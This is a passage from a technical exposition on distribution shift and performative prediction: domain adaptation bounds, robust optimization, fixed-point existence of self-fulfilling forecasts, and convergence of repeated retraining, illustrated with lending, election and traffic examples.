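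A change in the rule affects J, which the bank cannot estimate without outcomes from the new distribution. Since any classifier's errors on the old and new data add up to at least J, a classifier with a small error on the old data must have an error of almost J or more on the new data. This is why *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) states that a classifier trained on old data can never be approximately correct on the new data if the joint error is too large.

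Many methods try to make Δ small by transforming the features until old and new cases look alike. But even a divergence of zero may not be enough, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where the transformation itself causes the errors. Old inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and the outcome is 1 above −½. New inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and the outcome is 1 below 3/2. Before the transformation, a rule that predicts 1 between −½ and 3/2 makes no errors on either distribution.

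If we now add 1 to every old input and subtract 1 from every new one, both sets of inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so Δ is zero. But the outcome is 1 for old cases when the input is above ½, and for new cases when it is below ½, so every prediction is right for one population and wrong for the other. J therefore rises from 0 to 1, and the better a classifier fits the old data, the worse it does on the new.

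Zhao and colleagues also prove that aligning the features forces some error whenever outcome rates differ between the two populations. If the transformed features have the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses them predicts default for the same share of old and new applicants. If 10% of the old applicants and 30% of the new ones default, the classifier's error rates on the two groups must add up to at least 0.2.

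*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that under covariate shift, where the rule linking inputs to outcomes stays the same, a learner without outcomes from the new distribution still needs two other conditions. The old and new inputs must be similar, and some classifier must do well on both distributions. The learner can fail if either condition is missing, even when the other holds. The paper also describes pairs of tasks that look identical in the available training data, where reweighting greatly improves the result in one task and badly harms it in the other.

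Even a few outcomes from new applicants help. The bank can minimize a weighted average of the errors, with weight α on the new records and 1 − α on the old ones. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the expected value of this average differs from the new error by at most (1 − α)(Δ + J). In the threshold example, this bound is 0.31 with old records alone and 0.155 with α = ½. A larger α makes the result depend more on the small new sample. In their experiments on classifying sentiment in text, intermediate values of α did better than using only old records, using only new ones or weighting all records equally.

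### Guarantees over a ball of distributions

A bank may also want protection against shifts that have not happened yet. Distributionally robust optimization provides this by considering a set of distributions instead of only the training distribution. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe, 2022) describes a version in which the bank chooses a radius ρ and considers every distribution whose divergence from the training distribution is at most ρ. The bank then picks the model with the lowest worst-case risk over this set. If the new distribution is in the set, the model's risk cannot exceed that worst case, whether features, outcomes or the rule changed.

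One common divergence is the average of (w − 1)² over the old distribution, where w is the ratio of the new to the old probability of an outcome. For a group of applicants with identical features and a default rate of 10%, the ball of radius ρ = 0.04 contains all default rates from 4% to 16%. The usual forecast of 0.10 has a risk of 0.09 on the old distribution and 0.138 in the worst case. The robust forecast of 0.16 lowers the worst-case risk to 0.134 but raises the risk on the old distribution to 0.094. With ρ = 1.78, the ball includes a default rate of 50%, so the bank would forecast 0.5 and have a loss of 0.25 whether or not an applicant defaulted. The bank can't determine the right radius from the old records.

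A ball of this kind also excludes every distribution in which previously impossible cases can occur. It therefore excludes any distribution that includes customers with x between 0.8 and 1, however large the ball's radius. Balls based on the Wasserstein distance can include such distributions, because that distance allows probability to move to new values of x.

In an experiment by Peet-Pare and colleagues, robust training raised accuracy for a minority group but lowered it overall. They generated data in which 80% of people belonged to group A and 20% to group B, and no linear classifier could fit both groups well. The data reacted to the model. In the setting where they reacted least, ordinary training reached an accuracy of 89% on A and 54% on B, while robust training reached 69% and 67%. Overall accuracy was 83% with ordinary training and 68% with robust training. If the accuracy within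 each group stayed the same, robust training would have the higher overall accuracy only if group B made up more than about 61% of the population.

### Larger models and more data under natural shift

In recent evaluations, more training data usually improve performance under shift, while larger models help much less. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) studied eight tasks, including flight delays, delivery times and bank fraud. They increased the training set from 10,000 rows to as many as ten million and kept the test sets fixed. Most of the test sets came from a later period. Performance on the shifted test sets improved on most tasks, although on one financial task it levelled off at about a million rows. Larger neural networks did better on test rows from the old distribution, and their advantage grew with the training set. On the shifted test sets,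 they gave little or no consistent gain, and about 100,000 parameters were enough for the best performance on most tasks.

When Rubachev and colleagues used held-out rows from the old distribution to choose a network's settings and decide when to stop training, its performance on old data kept improving with more rows. But on the weather, flight-delay and cooking-time tasks, its performance on the shifted test set got worse, starting at around a million rows. Making these choices with rows closer to the test conditions generally prevented this, but a bank facing a sudden shift has no such rows with known outcomes.

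The variety of the training data seems to matter more than the amount. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, recognizes objects in sketches and paintings far better than older models trained on photographs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found at least 16 million sketches, paintings and other renditions in a collection of 200 million web images used to train CLIP models (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). When they trained CLIP only on natural images, it did noticeably worse on renditions. Much of its apparent robustness therefore came from training on the kinds of images that were supposed to be new to it. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that training on a greater variety of image styles substantially improves performance on an unseen style, but the model still does worse than one that has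 seen similar images.

*CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on gradually increasing disturbances, also finds that larger image models lose less accuracy. It attributes this to their higher accuracy on undisturbed images and finds no separate benefit from more parameters. Ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy after some shifts much better than after others. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.99 between accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and accuracy on a close replica of its test set. The correlation is about 0.6 for renditions, sketches and deliberately difficult images.

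Pretraining on data from the same field doesn't necessarily help either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites EarthShift, a benchmark that tested eight models for satellite and other geospatial data on new places, sensors and periods. Performance fell by roughly 15 to 20%, and models pretrained on Earth observation data were no more robust than those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared language models trained on one set of user prompts with models trained on prompts from the new period, user group or region. Across 192 such shifts, the models trained on the original set lost 73% of direct comparisons on average, as judged by another language model, whereas two equally good models would each lose at most half. The 73% is a rate of lost comparisons, not a drop in accuracy.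 The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

### A new distribution fixed in advance

All these methods treat the new distribution as fixed before the bank chooses its model. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) makes this point about earlier theory on distribution shift. Importance weights, Δ and J all refer to one particular new distribution. If that distribution is D(θ), the bank cannot collect even unlabelled applicants from it in advance, because it doesn't exist until the bank has chosen θ. Training on old records reweighted to match D(θ) would produce a different model, which would induce a different distribution. A robust guarantee would still hold if D(θ) stayed within the ball for every model the bank might choose, but the bank cannot work out how large a radius that requires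 from records collected before applicants react.

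## Why does feedback from predictions break the guarantee?

When the bank's forecasts change the data, the default probabilities it has to match depend on the model it picks. Neither half of the usual guarantee covers this case, because the approximation theorem requires a fixed target and the sample bounds require a fixed distribution.

### The order of the quantifiers

Let f_θ(x) be the true probability of default for features x after the bank has deployed model θ, and let G_θ(x) be that model's forecast. Without feedback, f_θ is the same function for every θ. With feedback, the bank needs a θ for which

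|G_θ(x) − f_θ(x)| < η for every x in K.

For any fixed θ, f_θ is an ordinary function, so if it is continuous, the theorem guarantees that some network G_θ′ stays within η of it on K. But deploying θ′ replaces f_θ with f_θ′, and the theorem doesn't limit the distance between G_θ′ and f_θ′. The bank could apply the theorem again to f_θ′, but the resulting network would have the same problem.

The theorem guarantees that for every target there is a network that fits it. This does not imply that there is a network that fits the target the network itself produces, which is what the bank needs. Similarly, for every number there is a larger one, but no number is larger than itself.

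The bank is looking for a fixed point, a model that stays the same when the bank deploys it and refits to the resulting data. A larger network makes each refit more exact, but whether a fixed point exists depends on how people react. Consider a group of applicants with identical features. Any model gives them all the same forecast q, and even a network with no hidden units can output any q, so extra capacity doesn't help. The bank only has to solve q = R(q), where R(q) is the forecast it gets by refitting after it deploys q.

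The sample bounds fail for a similar reason. The bound B concerns the candidates' risk on the distribution that produced the old records, but the bank will judge each candidate on the distribution that candidate induces. Perdomo and colleagues write that this dependence "defeats traditional theory for risk minimization". Landgrebe and Smith also say that the theorem presupposes a stable target, but they have in mind open-ended processes for which they doubt any such target exists. Feedback is a milder violation because every deployed model has a well-defined target.

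### Moving inputs and changing rules

Feedback can make forecasts less accurate by moving applicants to inputs for which the bank has no records, or by changing the probability of default at inputs for which it has many. The theorem still holds if the reaction only changes how applicants are distributed over K and the probability of default at each x stays the same. A network within η of that probability everywhere on K then has an excess risk of at most η² on D(θ), whichever θ the bank deploys and however strongly applicants react.

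But the bank can't confirm from its records that a network is this close everywhere. A shift caused by the model can also do more harm than an outside one, because it may bring in the applicants whom the model gets wrong. The bank's past borrowers all had x below 0.6, and its network gives 0.66 at x = 0.9, where the true probability is 0.81. If the bank sets interest rates by these forecasts, it undercuts lenders who know the true risk, so heavily indebted borrowers have a reason to apply. If they come to make up 10% of applicants, spread evenly between x = 0.8 and x = 1, the excess risk rises roughly fiftyfold, from about 0.00005 to about 0.0026. If the network had overestimated their risk, they would have borrowed elsewhere.

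*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) describes strategic classification as a setting in which only the features change, while the rule relating them to outcomes stays the same. That can be true when applicants pay off debts, but not when they only hide them. If everyone hides debt payments worth 0.1 of their income, applicants who report x = 0.5 actually have x = 0.6, so 36% of them default instead of 25%.

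Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also calculate how much the risk rises when the model in use changes. In their setup, the outcome is the sum of a fixed function of the features, noise, and α times the prediction the person received. A bank finds the best possible fit to records collected while one model is in use, then applies that fit while another model is in use. Under squared loss, the risk rises by α² times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. With α = 0.5 and predictions that differ by 0.2 for everyone, the increase is 0.01.

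A larger network can't reduce this loss, because the calculation assumes that the bank has already found the best fit to its records. The loss disappears only if α is zero or the two models make the same predictions. When the bank deploys the newly fitted model, the second condition requires it to make the same predictions as the model it replaces, which is again the condition for a fixed point.

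### Morgenstern's claim and the reply of 1954

Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that economic forecasts could not meet such a condition. Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, reports that Morgenstern made several arguments against forecasting and sometimes contradicted himself. He argued that economic samples were too small and too mixed for statistics, and that business cycles were not regular enough. He also argued that even if someone did produce a forecast, consumers would react to it and so make it false.

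One of Morgenstern's examples was Sherlock Holmes escaping from Professor Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to travel to Dover, he will wait for him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work this out too, which makes Dover safe again, and the reasoning never ends.

This shows that a forecast can make itself wrong, but not that every forecast must. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) asked when a public forecast could still come true, using a commodity price as their example. Herbert Simon studied the same problem for election forecasts that year. Both answers use a fixed-point theorem, and for a single forecast the proof is only a few lines long.

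Suppose R is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1 and takes values between 0 and 1. Then R(q) − q is at least zero at q = 0, where it equals R(0), and at most zero at q = 1, where it equals R(1) − 1. Since this difference is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere on the interval, so there is a q with R(q) = q. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain this with a drawing: nobody can draw a line from the left side of a square to the right side without touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil.

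Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters favour the underdog, so each point above 50% in a published forecast lowers her share by 0.4 points. If the forecast is q, her share is R(q) = 0.6 − 0.4(q − 0.5). If a pollster publishes 60%, she gets 56%, and if he publishes 56%, she gets 57.6%. But if he publishes 57.1%, she gets 57.1%, so the forecast is correct even though publishing it changed the result.

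For several forecasts at once, the proof uses Brouwer's theorem instead of the intermediate value theorem. Under Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map of a cube into itself has a fixed point. A bank with 100 groups of borrowers could therefore publish 100 correct default rates, even if each group reacted to the forecasts for all the others, as long as those reactions were continuous.

### What the theorem leaves out

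*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) points out that the proof doesn't show how to find the correct forecast. The pollster could solve for 57.1% only because he knew R. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) notes that knowing R includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. If only half of the voters believe it, the candidate loses 0.2 points instead of 0.4, and the correct forecast is 58.3%. If the pollster assumed full belief and published 57.1%, she would win 58.6%.

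There may also be several correct forecasts. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, from people who do the same, like depositors in a bank run. Depositors may leave their money in if a trusted forecast predicts calm and rush to withdraw it if the forecast predicts a run, so either forecast can turn out to be correct. The theorem doesn't determine which one the forecaster should publish.

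Some economic models don't meet the theorem's conditions. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied an economy in which people trade under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

For learned models, the closest counterpart is a result by Perdomo and colleagues on performative stability. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower risk on the distribution that the stable model induces, so retraining on that distribution returns the same model. They prove that a stable model exists if the distribution map has a finite sensitivity, the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, and the loss is continuous in the data and parameters and convex in the parameters. Convexity means that the loss halfway between any two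 parameter settings is never higher than the average of the losses at those settings.

A linear score with squared loss is convex in this sense, but a network with a hidden layer generally isn't. Without convexity, a small change in the data can make the best fit jump to a distant set of weights, and the jump may skip the point where the model would have matched the data its own predictions produce. This existence result therefore does not cover neural networks, the models to which the universal approximation theorem applies.

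### When no forecast is correct

If the data distribution does not change continuously with the prediction, there may be no correct forecast. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats an example from the original work on performative prediction. The model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is squared. The outcome is 0 if θ is above ½ and 1 otherwise, so no θ matches the outcome it produces.

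If the model forecasts 0.9, the outcome is 0, so the best fit to the resulting data is θ = 0. Deploying that model makes the outcome 1, so the next best fit is θ = 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever. Every forecast is off by at least ½, and the lowest possible loss is 0.25, at θ = ½. This is true even though the data contain no noise, since once any model is in use, the outcome is certain and some other model would predict it perfectly.

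Adding features and hidden units doesn't change this. If every person reacts in this way, a network that gives each person a different forecast between 0 and 1 is still wrong by at least 0.5 for everyone. A network can approximate the reaction well except very close to the jump, but the approximation may be misleading. For example, the function 1 − σ(1000(q − 0.5)), where σ is the logistic sigmoid, is almost 1 below 0.5 and almost 0 above it. Because it is continuous, it has a fixed point, at q = 0.5, but the actual outcome at that forecast is 1. An institution that relied on this approximation would conclude that a correct forecast exists when there is none.

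Jumps of this kind occur wherever people act on a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils receive extra support if their predicted probability of graduating is below a cut-off, and the actual probability changes abruptly at that point. Suppose the cut-off is 70%, and a certain pupil would graduate with probability 65% without support and 80% with it. No forecast for her is correct, because any forecast below 70% gets her the support and raises her probability to 80%, while any other forecast leaves it at 65%. The problem arises only for pupils whom support would lift across the cut-off. If a pupil's chances are 75% without support and 85% with it, a forecast of 75% is correct, because it is above the cut-off and she receives no support.

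Random forecasts offer a partial solution. In the example with θ, an institution could publish 0.50 on half of days and 0.51 on the others. The outcome would be 1 on half of them, so the average forecast of 0.505 would nearly equal the average outcome of 0.5. Perdomo proves that this approach works for any reaction, continuous or not, if predictions affect only outcomes and outcomes are bounded. His algorithm adjusts its model after each observed outcome. For each new case, the final predictor uses one of these past models, chosen at random.

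The gap between average forecast and average outcome then shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of observed cases. The same holds if the average weights some people or forecasts more than others, as long as the weights come from a finite list and vary continuously with the forecast. In the example, the outcome is always 1 after a forecast of up to ½ and 0 after a higher one, so a check that separated these two groups would still reveal the error. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass every such check and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

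### Noise and miscalibration

A simple forecast example makes it possible to calculate how feedback affects the loss. Let the probability of the outcome after the publication of forecast q be

R(q) = 0.5 + s(q − 0.5),

where s lies between −1 and 1 so that R(q) is always a probability. If s is positive the forecast is self-fulfilling, if s is negative it is self-negating, and if s is zero nobody reacts.

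The outcome is 1 with probability R, which gives a squared loss of (1 − q)², and 0 with probability 1 − R, which gives q². The expected loss is therefore

R(1 − q)² + (1 − R)q² = R − 2Rq + q².

Adding and subtracting R² turns this into

expected loss = R(1 − R) + (R − q)².

The first term is noise, the loss that would remain even if the forecast were exactly R. The second is miscalibration, the squared distance between the forecast and the probability it produces. For a forecast of 0.9, the two terms are as follows:

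| s | Probability after the forecast | Noise | Miscalibration | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.360 | 0.570 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.410 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.148 | 0.006 | 0.154 |

In ordinary supervised learning the forecast can't affect the noise, so a lower loss always means a more accurate forecast. Here q influences both terms. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* says a forecaster can improve its score in the same two ways, by becoming more accurate and by making the outcome more predictable.

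Capacity can help only with miscalibration. On data collected under an earlier forecast, R is a fixed number, and a more flexible model may bring q closer to it. But publishing the new q changes R, so the miscalibration disappears only if q is a fixed point. Since R(q) − q = (1 − s)(0.5 − q), the only fixed point is q = 0.5 unless s = 1, in which case every forecast is correct. At 0.5 the noise is 0.25, the highest value possible for a yes-or-no outcome. The value of s determines whether retraining leads to this forecast, and for some values a miscalibrated forecast has a lower loss.

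### Treating the prediction as an input

One objection is that the target only seems to move because the model leaves out one of the target's causes, the forecast itself. Let R(x, q) be the probability of default for an applicant with features x who receives forecast q. R doesn't depend on which model produced the forecast. If R is continuous, then by the universal approximation theorem, a network that takes q as an additional input can approximate it to within any error η > 0. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues study this strategy under the name "predicting from predictions".

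The objection is right that a network can represent the response, as long as each person reacts only to their own forecast. Traffic doesn't meet this condition, because the travel time on a side road depends on the forecasts the navigation service gave all the other drivers. The additional input would then have to describe the whole model, which may have millions of parameters.

Even when the condition holds, the bank's records don't show what would have happened under other forecasts. A deployed model usually gives everyone with the same features the same forecast, so for each x the bank observes only one value of q. Suppose the deployed model forecasts x², and the records show that applicants default with probability 0.9x². Three different responses would fit these records perfectly:

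- R(x, q) = 0.9x², so the forecast has no effect.
- R(x, q) = 0.4x² + 0.5q, so both debt and the forecast matter.
- R(x, q) = 0.9q, so only the forecast matters.

For an applicant with x = 0.5, the correct forecast is 0.225 under the first response, 0.20 under the second and 0 under the third. More records from the same model won't show which response is the real one, and a larger network won't either, because it can represent all three. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove in general that data from a model without randomness can't determine the response without further assumptions about it.

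Another test of the strategy used census data about income, with simulated reactions to the predictions. When the data did not make it possible to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the features, including the prediction as an input led to larger errors under a new model than leaving it out. Randomizing some forecasts would supply the missing data, but a lender would then have to set some interest rates at random.

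Even if the bank knew the response, it would have to solve q = R(x, q) for each x. Under the second response, the solution is q = 0.8x². If the bank instead deployed the best fit to its current records, applicants with x = 0.5 would receive a forecast of 0.225 but default with probability 0.2125.

Once the bank has a solution q*(x) for every x in K, it can use the approximation theorem again. If q* is continuous, it is a fixed target, and some network stays within η of it. Suppose also that a change in the forecast changes the probability of default by at most L times as much. The network's forecast is within η of q*(x) and the resulting probability of default is within Lη of q*(x), so the two differ by at most (1 + L)η. Under the second response, L is 0.5, so the forecasts of a network within 0.01 of 0.8x² would differ from the default probabilities they produce by at most 0.015.

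## Does repeated retraining settle down?

A bank that doesn't know how applicants respond can't solve for a correct forecast, but it can keep retraining and hope that each new model changes the data less than the last. Let G(θ) be the model with the lowest risk on D(θ). Repeated risk minimization replaces θ with G(θ) in every round. The model stops changing once G(θ) = θ, and a model that meets this condition is called performatively stable.

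In Perdomo and colleagues' coin example, with μ and ε both 0.2, the best fit to the data induced by θ is G(θ) = 0.2 + 0.2θ. Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the forecast for X = +1 and the coin's probability are both 0.75.

### The contraction theorem

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always behaves like this if the reaction is weak enough compared with the curvature of the loss. Their theorem uses two properties of the loss. It is γ-strongly convex if, for every data point, it curves upward in θ at least as much as the parabola (γ/2)‖θ‖². It is β-smooth if its gradient, the list of its slopes in each parameter, changes by at most β times as much as the data point or the parameters do. If the distribution map has sensitivity ε, then for any two models

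‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

When εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

To prove the inequality, let a = G(θ) and b = G(θ′) be the two refitted models. Let F be the risk on D(θ) and F′ the risk on D(θ′), both as functions of the parameters. Since a minimizes F, and the slope of a strongly convex function grows by at least γ per unit of distance from its minimum,

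(b − a)·∇F(b) ≥ γ‖b − a‖².

Since b minimizes F′, moving from b towards a cannot at first lower F′, so (b − a)·∇F′(b) ≤ 0. Subtracting this from the previous line gives

(b − a)·(∇F(b) − ∇F′(b)) ≥ γ‖b − a‖².

Both gradients average the same quantity, the gradient of the loss at b, but over different distributions. Wasserstein duality limits how far two such averages can differ. Suppose a function of the data changes by at most K per unit of distance. Carrying a mass m over a distance r then changes the function's average by at most K·m·r, so turning one distribution into the other changes it by at most K times the Wasserstein-1 distance. Here K is β‖b − a‖, by smoothness, and the distance is at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, by sensitivity. Therefore

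γ‖b − a‖² ≤ β‖b − a‖ · ε‖θ − θ′‖,

and dividing by γ‖b − a‖ gives the theorem's inequality.

By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. It converges because each change of model is at most εβ/γ times as large as the one before, and εβ/γ is less than 1, so the changes add up to a finite distance. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would bring them closer together, but retraining doesn't change a stable model.

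### Retraining a single forecast

In the forecast example, the only parameter is q and the response is R(q) = 0.5 + s(q − 0.5). The squared loss (y − q)² has slope 2(q − y), so β and γ are both 2 and cancel in the theorem's factor. A change in the forecast moves the outcome probability by |s| times as much, so the sensitivity is |s|, and so is the factor. The factor is exact here because refitting replaces q with R(q), which multiplies the distance from 0.5 by |s|.

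With s = 0.6, a forecast that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.74, 0.644 and 0.586, and after ten rounds 0.6% of the initial error is left. With s = −0.6, the error shrinks just as fast but changes sign each round, so the forecasts are 0.9, 0.26, 0.644 and 0.414. Convergence slows sharply as |s| approaches 1. At s = 0.99, reducing the error to 0.6% of its initial size takes 508 rounds, or more than forty years of monthly retraining.

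With s = −1.5, the formula gives probabilities below 0 or above 1 for extreme forecasts, so we clip R to [0, 1]. Starting from 0.6, retraining then gives 0.35, 0.725, 0.1625 and 1, then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A forecast of 1 makes the outcome impossible and a forecast of 0 makes it certain, so both forecasts have a loss of 1, the worst possible. The forecast 0.5 is still stable, but retraining never reaches it unless it starts there.

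Retraining can still converge when the factor is above 1. With s = 1.5, it settles on 1 if it starts above 0.5 and on 0 if it starts below. Both values are stable, self-fulfilling forecasts.

### What goes wrong without each assumption

Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each condition. In the one for strong convexity, the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is y = εθ, where ε is positive. This loss is linear in θ, so it is convex but not strongly convex. If θ is even slightly positive, y is positive too, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying that model makes y negative, so the next retraining gives θ = 1. Retraining alternates between the two forever, even if ε is one millionth. In ordinary supervised learning, a lack of strong convexity usually only slows training.

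Retraining can also fail to settle if the loss is not smooth. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case with a strongly convex loss that has a kink, in which retraining alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε), which is −50 if ε = 0.01.

An example with squared loss and the outcome y = 1 + εθ shows why the size of the factor matters. Retraining a model θ gives G(θ) = 1 + εθ, so the factor is ε. If ε = 1, every round adds 1 to θ and no stable model exists. If ε = 2, the model θ = −1 is stable, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, moving further from −1 each round.

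An institution can lower the factor by adding a penalty on large parameters, because this raises γ. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a penalty may eliminate the meaningful stable points. In the forecast example with s = −1.5, adding the penalty q² to the squared loss doubles γ and lowers the factor to 0.75, so retraining converges, but to a forecast of 0.36 for an outcome that then occurs with probability 0.71.

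### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues also tested retraining on the credit records of 18,357 people, of whom 45% had defaulted. Applicants could change three of the ten features: the share of their credit lines they used, the number of credit lines they had open and the number of real-estate loans they had. Each applicant shifted these features by ε times the model's weights, in the direction that lowered their predicted risk, without changing their chance of default. In every round the lender fitted a new logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

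Retraining settled within a few rounds for small values of ε, although only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition. It never settled for large values. The models oscillated in a version with two features. The simulation treated the records as the whole population and used a formula for the applicants' reactions, so it did not test the effects of sampling error or how real borrowers behave.

### Deploying after every record, or waiting

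The theorem assumes that each round finds the exact best fit to D(θ), which would take unlimited data. Perdomo and colleagues also give a version for finite samples, but the number of records it needs per round grows exponentially with the number of features.

Stochastic gradient descent needs far fewer records than full retraining, because it changes the parameters a little after every record. The institution must decide when to release the changed model. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) compare greedy deployment, which releases the model after every record, with lazy deployment, which makes many updates on data from the current model before releasing a new one. Their running example is a trip that takes longer in the rain. If rain adds 15 minutes, but drivers stay away when they see a long forecast, each extra forecast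 minute might shorten the trip by half a minute. The stable model then adds 10 minutes for rain, because that forecast reduces the delay from 15 minutes to 10.

Both policies converge to the stable model if εβ/γ is below 1 and the gradients are not too noisy. Under greedy deployment, the expected squared distance to the stable model falls like 1/k after k releases, the same rate as when predictions don't affect the data. Lazy deployment needs fewer releases but more data. For the expected squared distance to fall like 1/k², for example, the institution has to collect on the order of k^2.2 records between releases k and k+1, which is a constant times about 160 at the tenth release. In the experiments of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, greedy deployment generally did better when the population reacted weakly to the model, and lazy deployment did better when it reacted strongly.

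Small steps can also make a forecast converge when full retraining does not. Suppose the forecaster moves only a fifth of the way from q to R(q) at each step. Near 0.5, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.2(1 − s). With s = −1.5 the multiplier is 0.5, so the forecast converges instead of cycling between 0 and 1. With s = 1.5 it is 1.1, and the error grows however small the steps are. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that once the factor reaches 1, there are cases where gradient descent does not converge for any choice of step sizes.

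### Responses with memory

A distribution map leaves out all earlier models. On a music platform, however, listeners' habits depend on the whole history of recommendations, as Farina and Perdomo point out. Farina and Perdomo describe a model by Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj in which the data move only part of the way in each round:

Dₜ = (1 − α)Dₜ₋₁ + αD(θₜ).

Here Dₜ is the distribution in round t, and α, between 0 and 1, is how fast people react. If the forecaster retrains every round, each round multiplies the error by 1 − α(1 − s), the same formula as for partial steps. With α = 0.25 and s = 0.6, the multiplier is 0.9, so 35% of the error remains after ten rounds, compared with 0.6% when people react at once (α = 1).

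With α = 0.25 and s = −1.5, the multiplier is 0.375 and retraining converges, but only because the forecaster retrains before people have finished reacting. If the forecaster waited until the data stopped changing, it would have more complete data about the current model but a worse outcome, because each refit would again replace q with R(q) and the cycle between 0 and 1 would return.

### Neural networks

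The contraction theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss generally isn't convex in the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) solves this by assuming that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. Two networks with different weights but identical predictions then induce the same data. Squared loss is strongly convex in the predictions for any kind of model.

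They measure the distance between two models by the root-mean-square difference of their predictions for the original population. Their convergence condition is

√(Cε)·M/γ < 1.

As before, γ is the strong convexity of the loss, but now with respect to the prediction, and M is the largest slope of the loss with respect to the prediction. The sensitivity ε now limits the chi-squared divergence, the density-ratio measure that defined the ball in robust optimization. The divergence between the distributions that two models induce may be at most ε times the squared distance between the models. The condition on C holds if no model makes any kind of applicant more than C times rarer than in the original population.

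The proof follows that of the contraction theorem but replaces Wasserstein duality with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The averages of a function over two distributions differ by at most the square root of their chi-squared divergence times the function's root-mean-square size. This is why the condition contains a square root and needs a bound on the slope of the loss instead of smoothness.

This result still requires a convex class of functions, meaning that the average of any two functions in the class also belongs to it. Networks of a fixed size don't form such a class, since representing the average of two five-unit networks generally takes ten units. For real networks, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for squared loss. The factor doubles to 2√(Cε)·M/γ, and retraining only comes within a distance proportional to κ of a stable function, where κ is the error with which networks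 of the given size can approximate the true probabilities under every distribution they induce.

Mofakhami and colleagues appeal to universal approximation to justify a small κ. A larger network can therefore improve this guarantee, but it cannot lower the factor, and κ has to hold for every target that networks of that size might create. The result also assumes that training finds the best fit in every round, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

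The chi-squared condition is stricter than a bound on the Wasserstein-1 distance. The chi-squared divergence is infinite whenever one model leads to cases that are impossible under another, so the same set of cases must be possible under every model. The 2020 lending simulation violates this requirement because each applicant's features shift by an amount that depends on the model's weights, so two models generally produce different feature values for every applicant.

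Mofakhami and colleagues show that a Wasserstein bound would not be enough to guarantee that retraining settles down. In their counterexample, the data move so that the loss is lowest when the new weight times the old one equals 3.75. Retraining from a weight of 1.5 gives 2.5, and from 2.5 it gives 1.5. This cycle persists however small the sensitivity is.

Their experiment used the same credit data with a different reaction. Forecasts lie between 0 and 1 − δ, and the lender rejects an applicant whose forecast is f with probability f + δ. Rejected applicants replace their changeable features with those of a randomly chosen person. Here ε and C are both 1/δ, M is 1 − δ and γ is 1. The condition for convex classes becomes (1 − δ)/δ < 1, which holds when δ is above 0.5. The doubled version for real networks holds when δ is above 0.67.

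As the theory predicts, networks with 6, 8, 16 and 32 hidden units all settled at both δ = 0.7 and δ = 0.9. This is a mild test, because at δ = 0.7 the lender rejects at least 70% of applicants whatever the network forecasts, so the forecasts can change the rejection probability by at most 30 percentage points.

### Finding a stable model past the threshold

When the factor exceeds 1, a method other than retraining might still find a stable model. This is easy for a single forecast. With s = −1.5, a forecaster can publish 0.8, observe that the outcome is rarer than predicted, and conclude that the correct forecast is lower. Each further trial halves the interval that contains the correct forecast, 0.5.

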